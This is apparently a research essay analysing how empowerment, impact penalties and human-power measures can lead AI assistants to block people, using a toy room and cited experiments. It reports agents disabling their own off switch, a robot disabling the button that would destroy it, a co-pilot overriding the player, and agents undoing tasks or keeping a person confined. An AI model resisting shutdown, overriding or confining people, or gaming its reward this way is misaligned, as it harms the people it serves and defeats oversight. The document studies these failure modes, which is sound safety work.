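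Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that such an agent may avoid finishing if the credit at the end is negative. They also prove that if every step carries a penalty, there is no discounting and the agent can always reach an ending, its best policy is certain to finish eventually. For the assistant in the room, this suggests scoring the person's options only once, at the end, and penalising each step until then. The assistant would then have no reason to hold the door shut forever, but with several exits it would still favour the one that left the person with the most options.

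#### The sushi belt

Rewarding an agent for keeping future tasks possible can also give it a reason to stop another person from finishing theirs. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't complete any future task that involves it. With the future-task reward, the agent took the sushi off the belt in every episode. With no extra reward, it went straight to its own goal and left the sushi alone.

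"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" stopped the interference by ignoring future tasks that would have been impossible if the agent had done nothing. The agent then got no credit for keeping the sushi uneaten, so it left the dish on the belt.

### Finishes that are final

Some endings are final, and a model that adds later tasks after them is wrong. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) shows how such a model can change the way an agent treats death. Its agents played Atari games with curiosity as their only reward. The researchers removed the end-of-game signal to keep the agents from learning from it, so each new game followed directly from the last. Death then became an ordinary event, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

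That would be dangerous in an assistant. Suppose the room also has an open shaft that kills anyone who steps into it, and the model returns the person to the room one step after they finish or die. At *n* = 2, the shaft adds a ninth outcome and raises the person's score from 3 bits to 3.17, wherever they are, so an assistant that could cover the shaft would leave it open.

The designer therefore has to add later tasks only to the endings that people survive. This requires some knowledge of the world, but not of the person's goal. A designer can know that the exit leads to a street and that a fall down the shaft is fatal without knowing whether the person wants to go out.

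Many finishes are final only from the assistant's point of view. Suppose the person leaves the building for good and has 20 places to go in the street outside. A model that returned them to the room or gave them a score of zero would be wrong. If they can reach any of the 20 places in one step, they have log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, more than they had in the room, so modelling the street gives the assistant an accurate reason to open the door.

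The posted letter is harder to model because putting it back in the sender's hand would hide the fact that posting is irreversible. For someone who writes often, the designer could instead supply a new letter after each one and record how many the person has posted. Over two steps, a person at the letterbox can then end in any of the seven places with no letters posted, in any of the seven with one posted, or at the letterbox with two posted. That makes 15 outcomes, or 3.91 bits, both before and after they post the first letter, so posting it doesn't reduce their options.

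This would be wrong for a letter of resignation, which the person sends once. In an accurate model, they lose one bit by posting it, so the assistant still has a small reason to cover the letterbox.

The future-task score strengthens that reason. There are now 14 possible goals, one for each combination of a place and a posted or unposted letter. If all are equally likely and γ = 0.9, posting lowers the person's score from 0.87 to 0.46, because half of the goals require an unposted letter. Someone who has just resigned is unlikely to have one of those goals. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which future tasks are likely. That would reduce the error, but the designer would again need to know something about what people want.

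There are no later tasks to add after a death. If a dying patient refuses further treatment, an accurate model assigns the patient zero empowerment after death. An assistant that adds up empowerment over time therefore has a reason to obstruct the refusal for as long as treatment would leave the patient any options.

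## The weight of the penalty and the baseline it is measured from

Even if a finished task has an empowerment score of zero, a designer can get the assistant to allow it by adding a separate reward for finishing. Whether this works depends on the weight given to empowerment relative to that reward. Du and colleagues encountered this weighting problem in 2020 when they trained a co-pilot for a moon-landing computer game.

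### A co-pilot that hovered

In Lunar Lander, the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The player loses points if the craft crashes, flies off the screen or runs out of time. Du and colleagues added a co-pilot that could override the player's commands. The co-pilot earned a reward for landing in the right place, but it couldn't see the flags and had to infer their position from the player's last 20 commands. At every step it also earned a bonus equal to the player's empowerment multiplied by a weight.

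Calculating empowerment takes too long while someone is playing, so the program instead simulated ten random flights from each state and based the bonus on how widely their final positions varied. Unlike empowerment, this bonus also counts variety that is due to chance. One reviewer of the paper by Du and colleagues asked what a wheelchair with such a bonus would do at a busy road. The bonus could favour crossing through the traffic, because that can end in many more ways than using the pedestrian crossing.

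The same reviewer asked whether the bonus would encourage the co-pilot to prevent the landing. As the craft nears its landing site, more of the simulated flights end there, and the bonus shrinks. In the published paper, Du and colleagues confirmed that the co-pilot could prevent the landing. A higher weight on the bonus made it concentrate on keeping the craft stable, and if the weight was too high, it overrode the player and hovered.

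The weights tested with simulated pilots ranged from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 gave the best results. The table shows how often each pilot landed successfully.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Co-pilot without the bonus | Co-pilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Repeats its last command 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Gives a wrong command 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
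| Steers left and right but never uses the main thruster | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each co-pilot, without knowing how the two differed. They landed 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it (*p* < 0.0001). They also agreed more strongly that the co-pilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control higher with the bonus (4.7 out of 7, against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions. The players' comments suggest that the craft was steadier but they had less control over the side thrusters.

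This is good evidence that a well-chosen weight can help people finish a task when the assistant is also rewarded for their finishing it. We can infer little from it about how high the weight can go before the assistant starts to block them, because the players tried only one weight above zero. Another reviewer pointed out that in both of the paper's test worlds, having more states within reach directly improved the chance of reaching the goal. A third wanted the weight explained more fully, since a bad value could harm the player's performance. Du and colleagues answered enough of these concerns for all the reviewers to recommend publication.

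### How large the reward for finishing has to be

We can calculate the necessary reward for the room with an absorbing exit. Suppose the assistant multiplies the person's empowerment by a weight *w* at every step and receives a single reward *C* when the person gets out. If the person leaves at the first opportunity, an open door is worth 3*w* now and *C* one step later. A shut door is worth 2.81*w* at every step. The assistant therefore opens the door if

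$$3w + \gamma C > \frac{w\log_2 7}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the right-hand side is 280.7*w*, so *C* has to be more than about 280*w*. For a person who leaves with probability *p* at each step, and who scores *a* with the door open and *b* with it shut, the condition is

$$C > w\left(\frac{b}{1-\gamma}-\frac{a-b}{\gamma p}\right).$$

With *C* = 0, this gives the blocking threshold from the section on discounting. The first term in the brackets is usually much larger than the second, so the reward needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). The assistant receives *C* once but gives up the person's empowerment at every later step.

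| Assistant's discount factor | Smallest reward that opens the door, if the person leaves at once |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.2*w* |
| 0.9 | 27.9*w* |
| 0.99 | 280.5*w* |
| 0.999 | 2,807*w* |

The required reward changes little if the person takes longer to leave. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is still 279*w* for someone who takes ten steps on average, and 261*w* for someone who takes 100.

### Why a weight that works once may not work again

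The necessary reward also depends on the number of places to stand in the room. At a discount factor of 0.99, it is 99*w* with two places and 664*w* with 100. If a designer tests the assistant in the seven-place room and settles on a reward of 300*w*, the assistant will lock people in when the room is larger.

Even the length of a time step affects how large the reward must be. If the designer makes the assistant act ten times a second instead of once, and adjusts the discount factor to keep the discount per second the same, the assistant counts the person's empowerment ten times as often but still receives the reward for finishing only once. The reward then has to rise from about 280*w* to nearly 2,800*w*, although nothing about the person or the room has changed.

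*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses the same difficulty with penalties for changing the world. The weight generally has to convert between units as well as set priorities. In the lander game, the bonus is a variance, so it depends on the square of the distances. If a programmer multiplied every distance in the game by ten, the bonus would be 100 times larger, and the best weight would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001.

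Using the same unit on both sides doesn't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues had an assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally. In 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the joint objective raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user again earned less reward, and Yang and colleagues note that there is no correct answer about whom to favour.

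#### When no weight is right

A weight can also be too low for the assistant to be useful. Suppose a trolley occupies one of the seven places in the room, and the effort of moving it lowers the assistant's reward. The person takes ten steps on average to leave. Clearing the place adds 0.19 bits at each step until then, which is worth about 1.77*w* in total at a discount factor of 0.99. If the reward for finishing is 1, the assistant holds the door shut unless *w* is below about 0.0036. At that weight, clearing the place is worth only 0.006. If moving the trolley lowers the reward by more than that, no weight makes the assistant both move it and let the person out.

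Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be very small. Designers often start with a heavy penalty, under which the system does nothing, and lower it until the system does its job. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, suggest that this reduces the risk of using an agent that isn't cautious enough. But Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps may go straight from a value that causes inaction to one that causes harm.

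Changing the penalty's weight cannot fix a measure that treats good and bad outcomes alike. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant penalised for the total mass of its waste. A heavy penalty shuts the plant down, while a light one lets it run but may favour a process whose waste is toxic. In the room, the exit and a fatal shaft both lead to a score of zero. If the designer offers the same reward for any ending, the assistant either leaves both open or blocks both, so the designer has to specify which ending earns the reward.

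In experiments, researchers can tune the weight because they already know what the agent should do. For their 2018 paper on side effects, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each small test world. They chose the weight with the best score, which the agent never saw and which also reflected whether it had behaved safely. A designer who had such a score for a person's tasks would already know when to allow a task to be finished.

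### Measuring the loss from a baseline

The drop penalty applies only when the person's empowerment is below a baseline, so the choice of baseline can matter as much as the weight. To compare baselines, suppose the exit is absorbing, the door stays as it is until the assistant changes it, and the person goes out as soon as they can. The person moves just after the assistant in each step, so if the assistant opens the door, they are outside by the end of that step.

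The simplest baseline is the starting state. If the door is open at the start, the baseline is 3 bits. A person who leaves has zero bits, so the penalty is 3β at every step from then on. If the assistant holds the door shut, the penalty is only 0.19β per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, these penalties add up to 300β and 19β, so the assistant blocks the exit unless the reward for finishing is more than 281β. This is almost the same result as under the level objective, because subtracting both options' scores from a fixed number doesn't change the size of the difference between them.

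Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the starting-state baseline, agents penalised for losing options in the sushi-belt world kept the dish from the customer. In a similar world, Turner and colleagues found that an agent with this baseline stopped a pallet on its way to a person. These penalties covered the agent's own options, but the same problem arises with a person's, because the starting-state baseline counts every loss since the start against the assistant, including losses that people choose for themselves.

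#### If the assistant had done nothing

Another baseline is the state that would exist now if the assistant had done nothing since the start. If the door is open and the person would leave anyway, their empowerment is zero both in the baseline and in reality, so the assistant incurs no penalty when they finish unaided.

The calculation changes if the door starts shut. If the assistant does nothing, the person stays locked in with 2.81 bits. If it opens the door and they leave, they have zero bits, so the assistant incurs a penalty of 2.81β at every step from then on. It incurs this penalty only when the person needs its help to leave, even though the person and the exit are the same in both cases.

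The assistant also has to predict what the person would have done without it. Krakovna and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the agent a perfect model of its small worlds. If an assistant wrongly predicts that the person would have stayed in the open room, the baseline is 3 bits, and the assistant is penalized 3β per step even if the person finishes unaided.

#### Paying once instead of at every step

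Turner and colleagues introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction. At each step, it compares the actual state with the one that would have followed if the assistant had done nothing during that step alone. The assistant incurs a penalty of 2.81β when it opens the shut door and the person leaves. At the next step, the person is already outside and would stay there whatever the assistant did, so it incurs no further penalty. A reward of 2.81β is therefore enough to offset the penalty for helping, compared with 281β when the comparison goes back to the start.

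Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, also scales the penalty to the situation. It measures how well the agent could pursue each of a set of other goals, adds up the changes an action causes, and divides that sum by the agent's total ability to pursue those goals after doing nothing. Ending the episode makes all the other goals unattainable, so the result is always 1. With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty weight of λ, the agent receives 1 − λ for finishing. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes by reaching the goal. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67 in all five of their test worlds.

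We can scale the drop in the person's empowerment in the same way. The penalty for opening the door for someone who then leaves is β × 2.81/2.81, which is β. In a room with 100 places it is also β, whatever the discount factor. Any reward above β, which the designer still has to supply, therefore outweighs the penalty for finishing in both rooms. This makes it much easier to use the same weight in different tasks.

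### Charging for rises as well as drops

An assistant may still stop a person from finishing even when the finish incurs no penalty. Suppose the person is about to leave unaided and the assistant shuts the door. They now have 2.81 bits instead of the zero they would have had outside. A penalty for drops counts this as a gain and is therefore zero, so the assistant has no reason to leave the door alone. If shutting it helped the assistant even slightly with its own task, it would lock the person in.

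Penalizing increases removes this loophole, because shutting the door then incurs a penalty of 2.81β. The assistant receives this penalty at every step until it lets the person out if the baseline is inaction since the start, but only once if the baseline is stepwise.

The closest experimental evidence comes from agents with an off switch. In a test world from Turner and colleagues, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables the switch. Shutdown would leave it with no options, so avoiding shutdown counts as an increase in options. An agent penalized only for reducing its options disabled the switch and went on to its goal. An agent that was also penalized for increasing them, and that looked several steps ahead, let itself be shut down. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern when the baseline was inaction since the start. The agents in these experiments were protecting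 their own options, but the penalty is calculated the same way when an assistant keeps a person from leaving in order to protect that person's options.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues propose, is another way to close the loophole. It measures how much harder each state has become to reach and averages the losses, so a gain in one state can't cancel a loss in another. We can apply it to the room, defining states only by the person's location and ignoring how long they take to get there. If the assistant locks in someone who would have left, they gain access to seven places but lose access to the outside. The average loss is 1/8, so the penalty is β/8 even though it counts only losses. If the assistant opens a shut door and the person leaves, they lose access to the seven places, so the assistant still incurs a penalty of 7β/8 for helping them finish.

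#### What it costs to charge for rises

Penalising rises in a person's options penalises help that people would welcome. If the assistant opens a shut door for someone who then decides to stay, that person has one more option and the assistant incurs a penalty of 0.19β. If the exit leads to a street with 20 places within reach, the person has 4.32 bits outside, 1.51 more than in the locked room. The assistant then incurs no penalty for opening the door if only drops are penalised, but a penalty of 1.51β if both drops and rises are. Krakovna and colleagues make the same general point, that penalising all differences can get in the way of desirable changes.

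The street also removes the original reason to penalize increases in empowerment. If the person would have left without help, locking them in now reduces their empowerment by 1.51 bits, so penalizing decreases is enough to discourage it.

Rescues are a more serious problem. Lindner and colleagues warn that doing nothing is not always safe, for example when a system is driving a car on a motorway. In the room, someone about to step into the fatal shaft would have zero bits if the assistant did nothing. Covering the shaft keeps them alive with 3 bits. If increases are penalized, the penalty for saving them is therefore 3β, slightly more than the penalty for locking them in.

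In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) explains that the baseline is meant to describe what happens by default, not what should happen. If someone dies while a system is switched off, the death is not part of the system's impact. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it means a penalty measured from this baseline can't give the assistant a reason to rescue anyone.

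### When the effect comes later

The stepwise baseline gives a different result if the person needs an extra step to reach the exit. When the assistant opens the door, the person is still in the room and has 3 bits instead of 2.81, so a penalty for drops is zero. By the next step, the door is already open and the person would leave even if the assistant now did nothing, so the penalty is zero again and the assistant has helped them finish without incurring any.

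The same gap can hide harm. Vika gives the example of an agent that drops a vase from a tall building. By the time the vase hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing. To catch such delayed effects, Turner and colleagues and Krakovna and colleagues predict what would follow if the agent took the action and then did nothing more, and what would follow if it did nothing instead. With a discount factor of 0.99, the version that Krakovna and colleagues use gives a drop of 2.78 bits when the assistant opens the door, so the assistant can no longer finish without a penalty.

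#### Help that the assistant has a reason to undo

The stepwise baseline also makes the assistant's past mistakes part of the default. Suppose the assistant locks in someone who was about to leave. At the next step, being locked in is the default, so letting them out counts as help and incurs a penalty of 2.81β. If the baseline is instead inaction since the start and the penalty includes rises, the assistant incurs 2.81β for every step it keeps them in, which gives it a reason to correct the mistake.

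But that baseline also gives the assistant a reason to undo good work. In one world that Krakovna and colleagues tested, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Some versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if they had done nothing. An assistant might similarly open the door for a person whose goal is at the closed end of a corridor, collect its reward when they reach the goal, and then try to get them back into the room.

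Vika suggests giving the reward at every step while the task remains done. For the absorbing exit, a reward of more than 2.81β per step would outweigh the penalty for opening a shut door at any discount factor, since both continue. Lindner and colleagues object that this can encourage an agent to overlook side effects after it finishes the task and to resist being switched off, because it continues to receive the reward. The approach also requires a task with a clear finished state.

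Vika's other suggestion is to restart the baseline whenever the agent receives its reward. Once the person is out, the new baseline has them already outside, so the assistant incurs no further penalty. This works only if the reward arrives at the right moment, so the designer again has to identify when the task is finished.

### A random assistant as the baseline

In Disempower-Grid, the baseline for a bystander is the total empowerment they would have over an episode with an assistant that acts at random, rather than one that does nothing.

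With an absorbing finish, this comparison could count imprisonment as a benefit. Suppose a random assistant opens or shuts the door with equal probability at each step. The person gets out after two steps on average, having collected just under 6 bits. If the trained assistant keeps them locked in forever, they collect 281 bits at a discount factor of 0.99, an apparent gain of about 275 bits. Disempower-Grid avoids this because its goals reappear, but anyone applying the comparison to tasks that end would have to change how it scores the finish.

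### Which finishes each baseline protects

The next table shows the assistant's choice at a discount factor of 0.99 if the exit is absorbing and the person leaves in the same step that leaving becomes possible. "Unaided" means the door is open unless the assistant shuts it, and "aided" means the door is shut unless the assistant opens it.

| Baseline for the person's empowerment | Unaided finish | Aided finish |
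|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Blocks it unless the reward is above 281β | Refuses to help unless the reward is above 281β |
| Inaction since the start, drops only | No preference | Refuses to help unless the reward is above 281β |
| Inaction since the start, drops and rises | Allows it, because blocking costs 281β | Refuses to help unless the reward is above 281β |
| Stepwise inaction, drops only | No preference | Refuses to help unless the reward is above 2.81β |
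| Stepwise inaction, drops and rises | Allows it, because blocking costs 2.81β | Refuses to help unless the reward is above 2.81β |

Only the versions that penalize increases in the person's options protect their ability to finish the task unaided, and none of the five versions gives the assistant a reason to help them finish. The stepwise baseline greatly reduces the penalty for helping, but a person who can't open the door alone still depends on someone having chosen to attach a reward to their leaving.

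## Measures that count goals attained

Empowerment does not count whether a person has got what they wanted. Heitzig and Potham instead score a state by how well the person could attain each of many possible goals, and a goal they have already attained counts in full, even if the game ends there. To calculate this score, the assistant needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would behave given each one.

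### From a single goal to a long-term score

A goal is a set of states, namely those in which the person would have what they want. The goal-attainment capability for goal *g* in state *s* is

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is terminal and does not satisfy } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[C_g(s')\bigr] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here *s′* is the next state, and $\gamma_h$ is the person's discount factor, which makes goals that take longer to reach count for less. The average assumes that the person pursues *g* while the assistant follows its own policy. The result is the discounted probability that the person would reach the goal if they tried. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, a goal the person is certain to reach scores 0.99 if it takes one step and 0.98 if it takes two.

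The person's individual power, in bits, combines these capabilities:

$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to goals that the person can reliably attain. With ζ = 2, two goals that the person can attain for certain and without delay add 2 to the sum, while two goals that each come about half the time, whatever the person does, add only 2 × ¼ = ½. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry, since in a single choice with *k* outcomes, complete control then scores log₂ *k* and pure chance scores −log₂ *k*.

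Two more formulas combine the power of several people and extend it over time:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)},\qquad L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Bigr)^{\rho}\Bigr]$$

In the first formula, *h* runs over the people, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. In the second, *u* runs over the present and all later steps, and $\gamma_r$ is the assistant's discount factor. A higher η favours keeping power steady over time, and a higher ρ favours certainty. The assistant tends to choose actions that lead to higher *L*, but with some randomness in case the measure leaves out something important.

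For one person, with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the assistant is minimising a cost. Each step costs $2^{-W(s)}$, which is 1 divided by the sum of the capabilities raised to the power ζ. The total cost *K* from a state onwards is

$$K(s)=2^{-W(s)}+\gamma_r\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[K(s')\bigr],$$

without the second term if *s* is terminal. A person with eight goals within immediate and certain reach costs 1/8 per step, and a person with only one costs 1.

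Heitzig and Potham wanted to guard against disempowerment by protecting a person's last choice. With ξ = 1, if two people each start with 1 bit of power, no increase in one person's power can make up for the other falling to zero. But a person who finishes a task in a model where nothing follows also has zero bits.

### Goals that the person can leave

The measure works well for goals in dead ends. Suppose every place in the room and every cell of the three-cell corridor that ends in a wall is a possible goal. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a person in the last cell has attained that goal and can still walk to the other nine, which gives 3.24 bits. A person locked in the room has 2.78 bits. The person's score is also higher with the door open at every earlier step, so the assistant lets them through whatever its own discount factor is.

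The person's discount factor has the same effect here as the look-ahead horizon. If the factor is below about 0.91, the walk back adds so little to the goal's score that the goal scores less than the locked room, and a patient assistant blocks the corridor again.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) tested an earlier version of the measure in a small experiment. They trained a robot in a grid where a locked door separated a simulated person from their goal. The robot did not know the goal, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way. This is evidence that the measure favours opening routes, but the test did not include a choice between reaching a final goal and keeping other options open.

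### Asking before an irreversible act

Heitzig and Potham claim that their assistant will sometimes ask for confirmation before it obeys a command, especially if the act is irreversible, but will eventually obey. If it never obeyed, the person could not attain the goal, and their power would be lower.

Their worked case has a person who wants a robot to do either A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot first decides how many matching orders it will require, and commits to acting once it has them. Each order takes one step. If the orders in a round don't match, the round starts again. With *k* orders and an error rate of ε, the person's capability for either goal is

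$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\bigr)}.$$

The numerator is the discounted probability that all *k* orders are right. The denominator accounts for rounds the person has to repeat. With $\gamma_h$ = 0.99, the capability is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The robot therefore requires two orders, the original command and one confirmation. This reduces the chance of a wrong act from 10% to about 1.2%. A third order would reduce it further, but the added delay would outweigh that benefit.

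The case doesn't show that an assistant that gives weight to the future would obey. Heitzig and Potham set the robot's discount factor to 0, so it considers only the person's power before the first order and ignores what they can do after the act. The robot also can't refuse outright and can only choose how many orders to require.

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham say that a robot that cares about the person's later power will ask more often, because delay leaves the person with a choice for longer. We test this with the cost formula in the next table, using ζ = 2, a discount factor of 0.9 for the assistant and a person whose wish never changes. The table gives the total cost if the act ends the game, and if the game continues forever in a state where the person has attained one goal and can attain no other.

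| Orders required | Power before the first order | Total cost, terminal end | Total cost, absorbing end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 bits | 1.53 | 9.63 |
| 2 | 0.89 bits | 2.02 | 9.02 |
| 3 | 0.88 bits | 2.55 | 8.51 |

If the end state is absorbing, three orders are better than two, as the 2025 paper predicts. If it is terminal, the robot does best to obey the first order, because each further question adds another step's penalty. An assistant that looks ahead may therefore ask more often or stop asking, depending on how the designer codes the end state.

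Even with an absorbing end, the robot has a reason not to ask indefinitely. If it required twelve orders, both goals would be so hard to attain that the person would have −0.08 bits before the first order, less than the 0 bits they would have after the act. (Power can be negative here because the example counts only A and B as goals.) The robot has this reason only because the person needs the robot for every goal on the list. In the room, however, the person can attain seven of the eight goals with the exit door shut.

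### The room with an assistant that looks ahead

Heitzig and Potham don't calculate an example like the room, but we can apply their formulas to it. We set ζ to 2, the other exponents to 1, and the person's discount factor to 0.99. The possible goals are the seven places and the far side of the exit.

Behind the shut door, the person has attained one goal and can attain six others in one step. The sum is 1 + 6 × 0.99² = 6.88, which gives 2.78 bits and a penalty of 0.145 per step. With the door open, the sum is 7.86, which gives 2.97 bits and a penalty of 0.127. Beyond the exit, the person has attained one goal and can attain no others, so the sum is 1, which gives 0 bits and a penalty of 1.

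| What happens | Total cost, assistant's discount factor 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door stays shut | 0.29 | 1.45 | 14.53 |
| The person leaves at once, terminal exit | 0.63 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| The person leaves at once, absorbing exit | 1.13 | 9.13 | 99.13 |
| The door is open and the person stays | 0.25 | 1.27 | 12.72 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the assistant keeps the person in whether the exit is terminal or absorbing. At 0.9, it opens the door if the exit is terminal and blocks it if absorbing. The two codings gave the same total under the level objective, but here each step carries a penalty, which stops at a terminal state and continues in an absorbing one.

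With a terminal exit, the assistant opens the door if its discount factor is above about 0.85, so patience now helps the person leave. It also opens the door below about 0.02, where it barely considers the future. But above about 0.87, the assistant prefers the person to leave even if they would rather stay, because a single penalty of 1 is smaller than the total penalty for many more steps in the room. If the room also has a fatal shaft and the designer codes death as terminal, a fall carries the same penalty as leaving through the exit. At a discount factor of 0.9, the assistant would then score better if the person died at once than if they lived on in the open room.

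This effect comes from one of the axioms behind the formula, in which Heitzig and Potham require that adding a final state where everybody has unlimited power leaves the total unchanged. Adding a state where people have limited power therefore always makes the total worse. They chose the axiom to focus the assistant on disempowerment. It does no harm if every course of events has the same number of steps, but it matters when the assistant can influence how soon a course of events ends.

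#### Games without cycles

Heitzig and Potham assume a finite game without cycles, so no state can occur twice. The room and an absorbing exit both break this assumption, the room because the person can return to a place they have left, and the exit because its state repeats. We can remove the cycles by adding a clock to the state and ending the game after ten steps. At a discount factor of 0.9, the shut door then lowers the measure by 1.30, and a terminal exit still lowers it by 1.03. If the person's remaining steps outside also count, leaving lowers it by 5.99. The assistant makes the same choices as before.

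The calculation also assumes that the assistant expects the person to leave at once. Heitzig and Potham's assistant doesn't expect this, and in the 2025 paper it averages over goals drawn afresh with equal probability. The person in the room would then have a one-in-eight chance of leaving at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss is 1.13 for an open door with a terminal exit, 5.89 for an open door with an absorbing exit, and 1.45 for a shut door, so this doesn't change the assistant's choice either.

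Heitzig and Potham themselves use an absorbing state in an example about switching off the robot. Once the person has destroyed the robot, the state leads only back to itself, so the person loses the robot's help forever. They find that the robot usually leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it.

#### The coma pill

A case in the 2025 paper is much closer to an absorbing finish. A robot can give a person a pill that, if taken, puts them into a permanent coma. In the coma, they have attained one goal, staying alive, and can attain no other. Having the pill slightly increases the person's power while they are awake, because it gives them one more option. The robot must weigh this gain against the chance that the person takes the pill.

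If the person's other options are worth 100 goals and the robot's discount factor is 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it is below about one in a million per step. The threshold is even lower if the person could not reliably carry out the choice. Heitzig and Potham present this as protection against self-harm, and the result is reasonable when the outcome is a coma.

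But the formula applies equally to an absorbing exit, because it contains only the options the person has now, the value of the extra option, the chance that they use it and the robot's discount factor, with no term for harm. With the room's numbers and a discount factor of 0.99, the assistant leaves the door open only for someone who would stay for more than about 4,670 steps on average. The threshold was about 1,443 steps under the level objective, so the assistant blocks more people under the new measure. The threshold rises because losing nearly all of one's goals raises the penalty almost eightfold, while opening the door lowers it by only an eighth.

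Heitzig and Potham also suggest using their measure to limit an assistant that has another task. The assistant could take an action only if the expected cost from the next state onwards were no higher than it would be if the person's present power lasted forever. If the door starts shut and the discount factor is 0.9, that limit is 1.45. The assistant may then open the door if the exit is terminal, where the expected cost is 1.03, but not if it is absorbing, where the expected cost is 9.13.

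### What attainment guarantees about influence

Counting goals does correct a different fault of empowerment, its indifference to whether the person can use their influence for anything they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove how the two measures are related. They connect them through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the number of bits an observer learns about the person's goal by watching what happens. Write *G* for the goal, *A* for the person's actions and *X* for the trajectory. For a given state,

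$$B\;\le\;I(G;X)\;\le\;I(A\to X)\;\le\;E.$$

*B* is a minimum calculated from individual power, and *E* is the trajectory-based version of empowerment. The second quantity is goal revelation. The third is directed information, which measures how much the person's actual behaviour influences the trajectory when each action can depend on earlier states.

Suppose there are *N* equally likely goals and no trajectory satisfies more than one. If the person usually attains their goal, an observer can usually guess it by seeing which goal they attained. An inequality from information theory, Fano's inequality, turns the observer's largest possible error rate *e* into a minimum number of bits:

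$$B=\log_2 N-h(e)-e\log_2(N-1),\qquad e=1-\frac{2^{W}}{N}$$

Here *h*(*e*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the guess is wrong, and *B* is zero if *e* is no better than guessing at random. The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. The third holds because empowerment is the maximum over every way the person could behave, including how they actually behave.

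People who can attain their goals must have some influence, but influence doesn't guarantee attainment. An assistant can give someone a great deal of influence over useless switches, as in the example with four blocked goals. High goal revelation doesn't guarantee attainment either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that, 90% of the time, gives people whichever of two goals they pursue. The rest of the time, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. If somebody swaps the two controls, people get the other goal 90% of the time and never the one they pursue. An observer learns 0.9 bits about their goal in both cases.

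The same gap appears in the room. The figures here are for a single step without discounting, and they cover the seven goals the person has not yet attained (the other six places and the exit). With the door open, *B* and goal revelation are both 2.81 bits and empowerment is 3 bits. With the door shut, *B* falls to 1.85 bits, but goal revelation stays at 2.81. Someone who wants to leave tries the door and stays where they are. Nobody with another goal does that, so the observer can still tell that this person wants to leave.

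Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random one-step worlds with 50 states each. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the worlds, and the state with the highest *B* did in 41.8%. These worlds favoured agreement between the measures because every outcome was a possible goal and no control was mislabelled.

These results are a good reason to prefer attainment to empowerment when scoring a person who has yet to act, but they don't settle how to score a person who has finished. The theorem covers one starting state and a fixed number of steps, and it excludes goals that the person has already attained. It also relies on the assistant's model of how people pursue their goals, so if that model is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the real person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation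 or individual power is safe as an assistant's only objective.

### Choosing and weighting the goals

The measure's advantage over empowerment depends on the list of goals. In the example with the switches, if the list contains only the four rooms the person might want to enter, access to the rooms gives 2 bits, while choosing the switches leaves every goal unattainable. But Heitzig and Potham require every state to satisfy some goal, and in an appendix they consider making each state its own goal. This would avoid a hand-picked list in which some goals appear in many more variants than others. If each state is a goal, and there are three steps and no discounting, the scores equal those for empowerment over final states, 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 bits for the rooms, so the assistant again prefers the useless switches.

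A designer could instead give more weight to goals that people are likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum with an average over the assistant's beliefs about the person's goal, which it would update as it watched them:

$$W(s)=\log_2\sum_g q(g)\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

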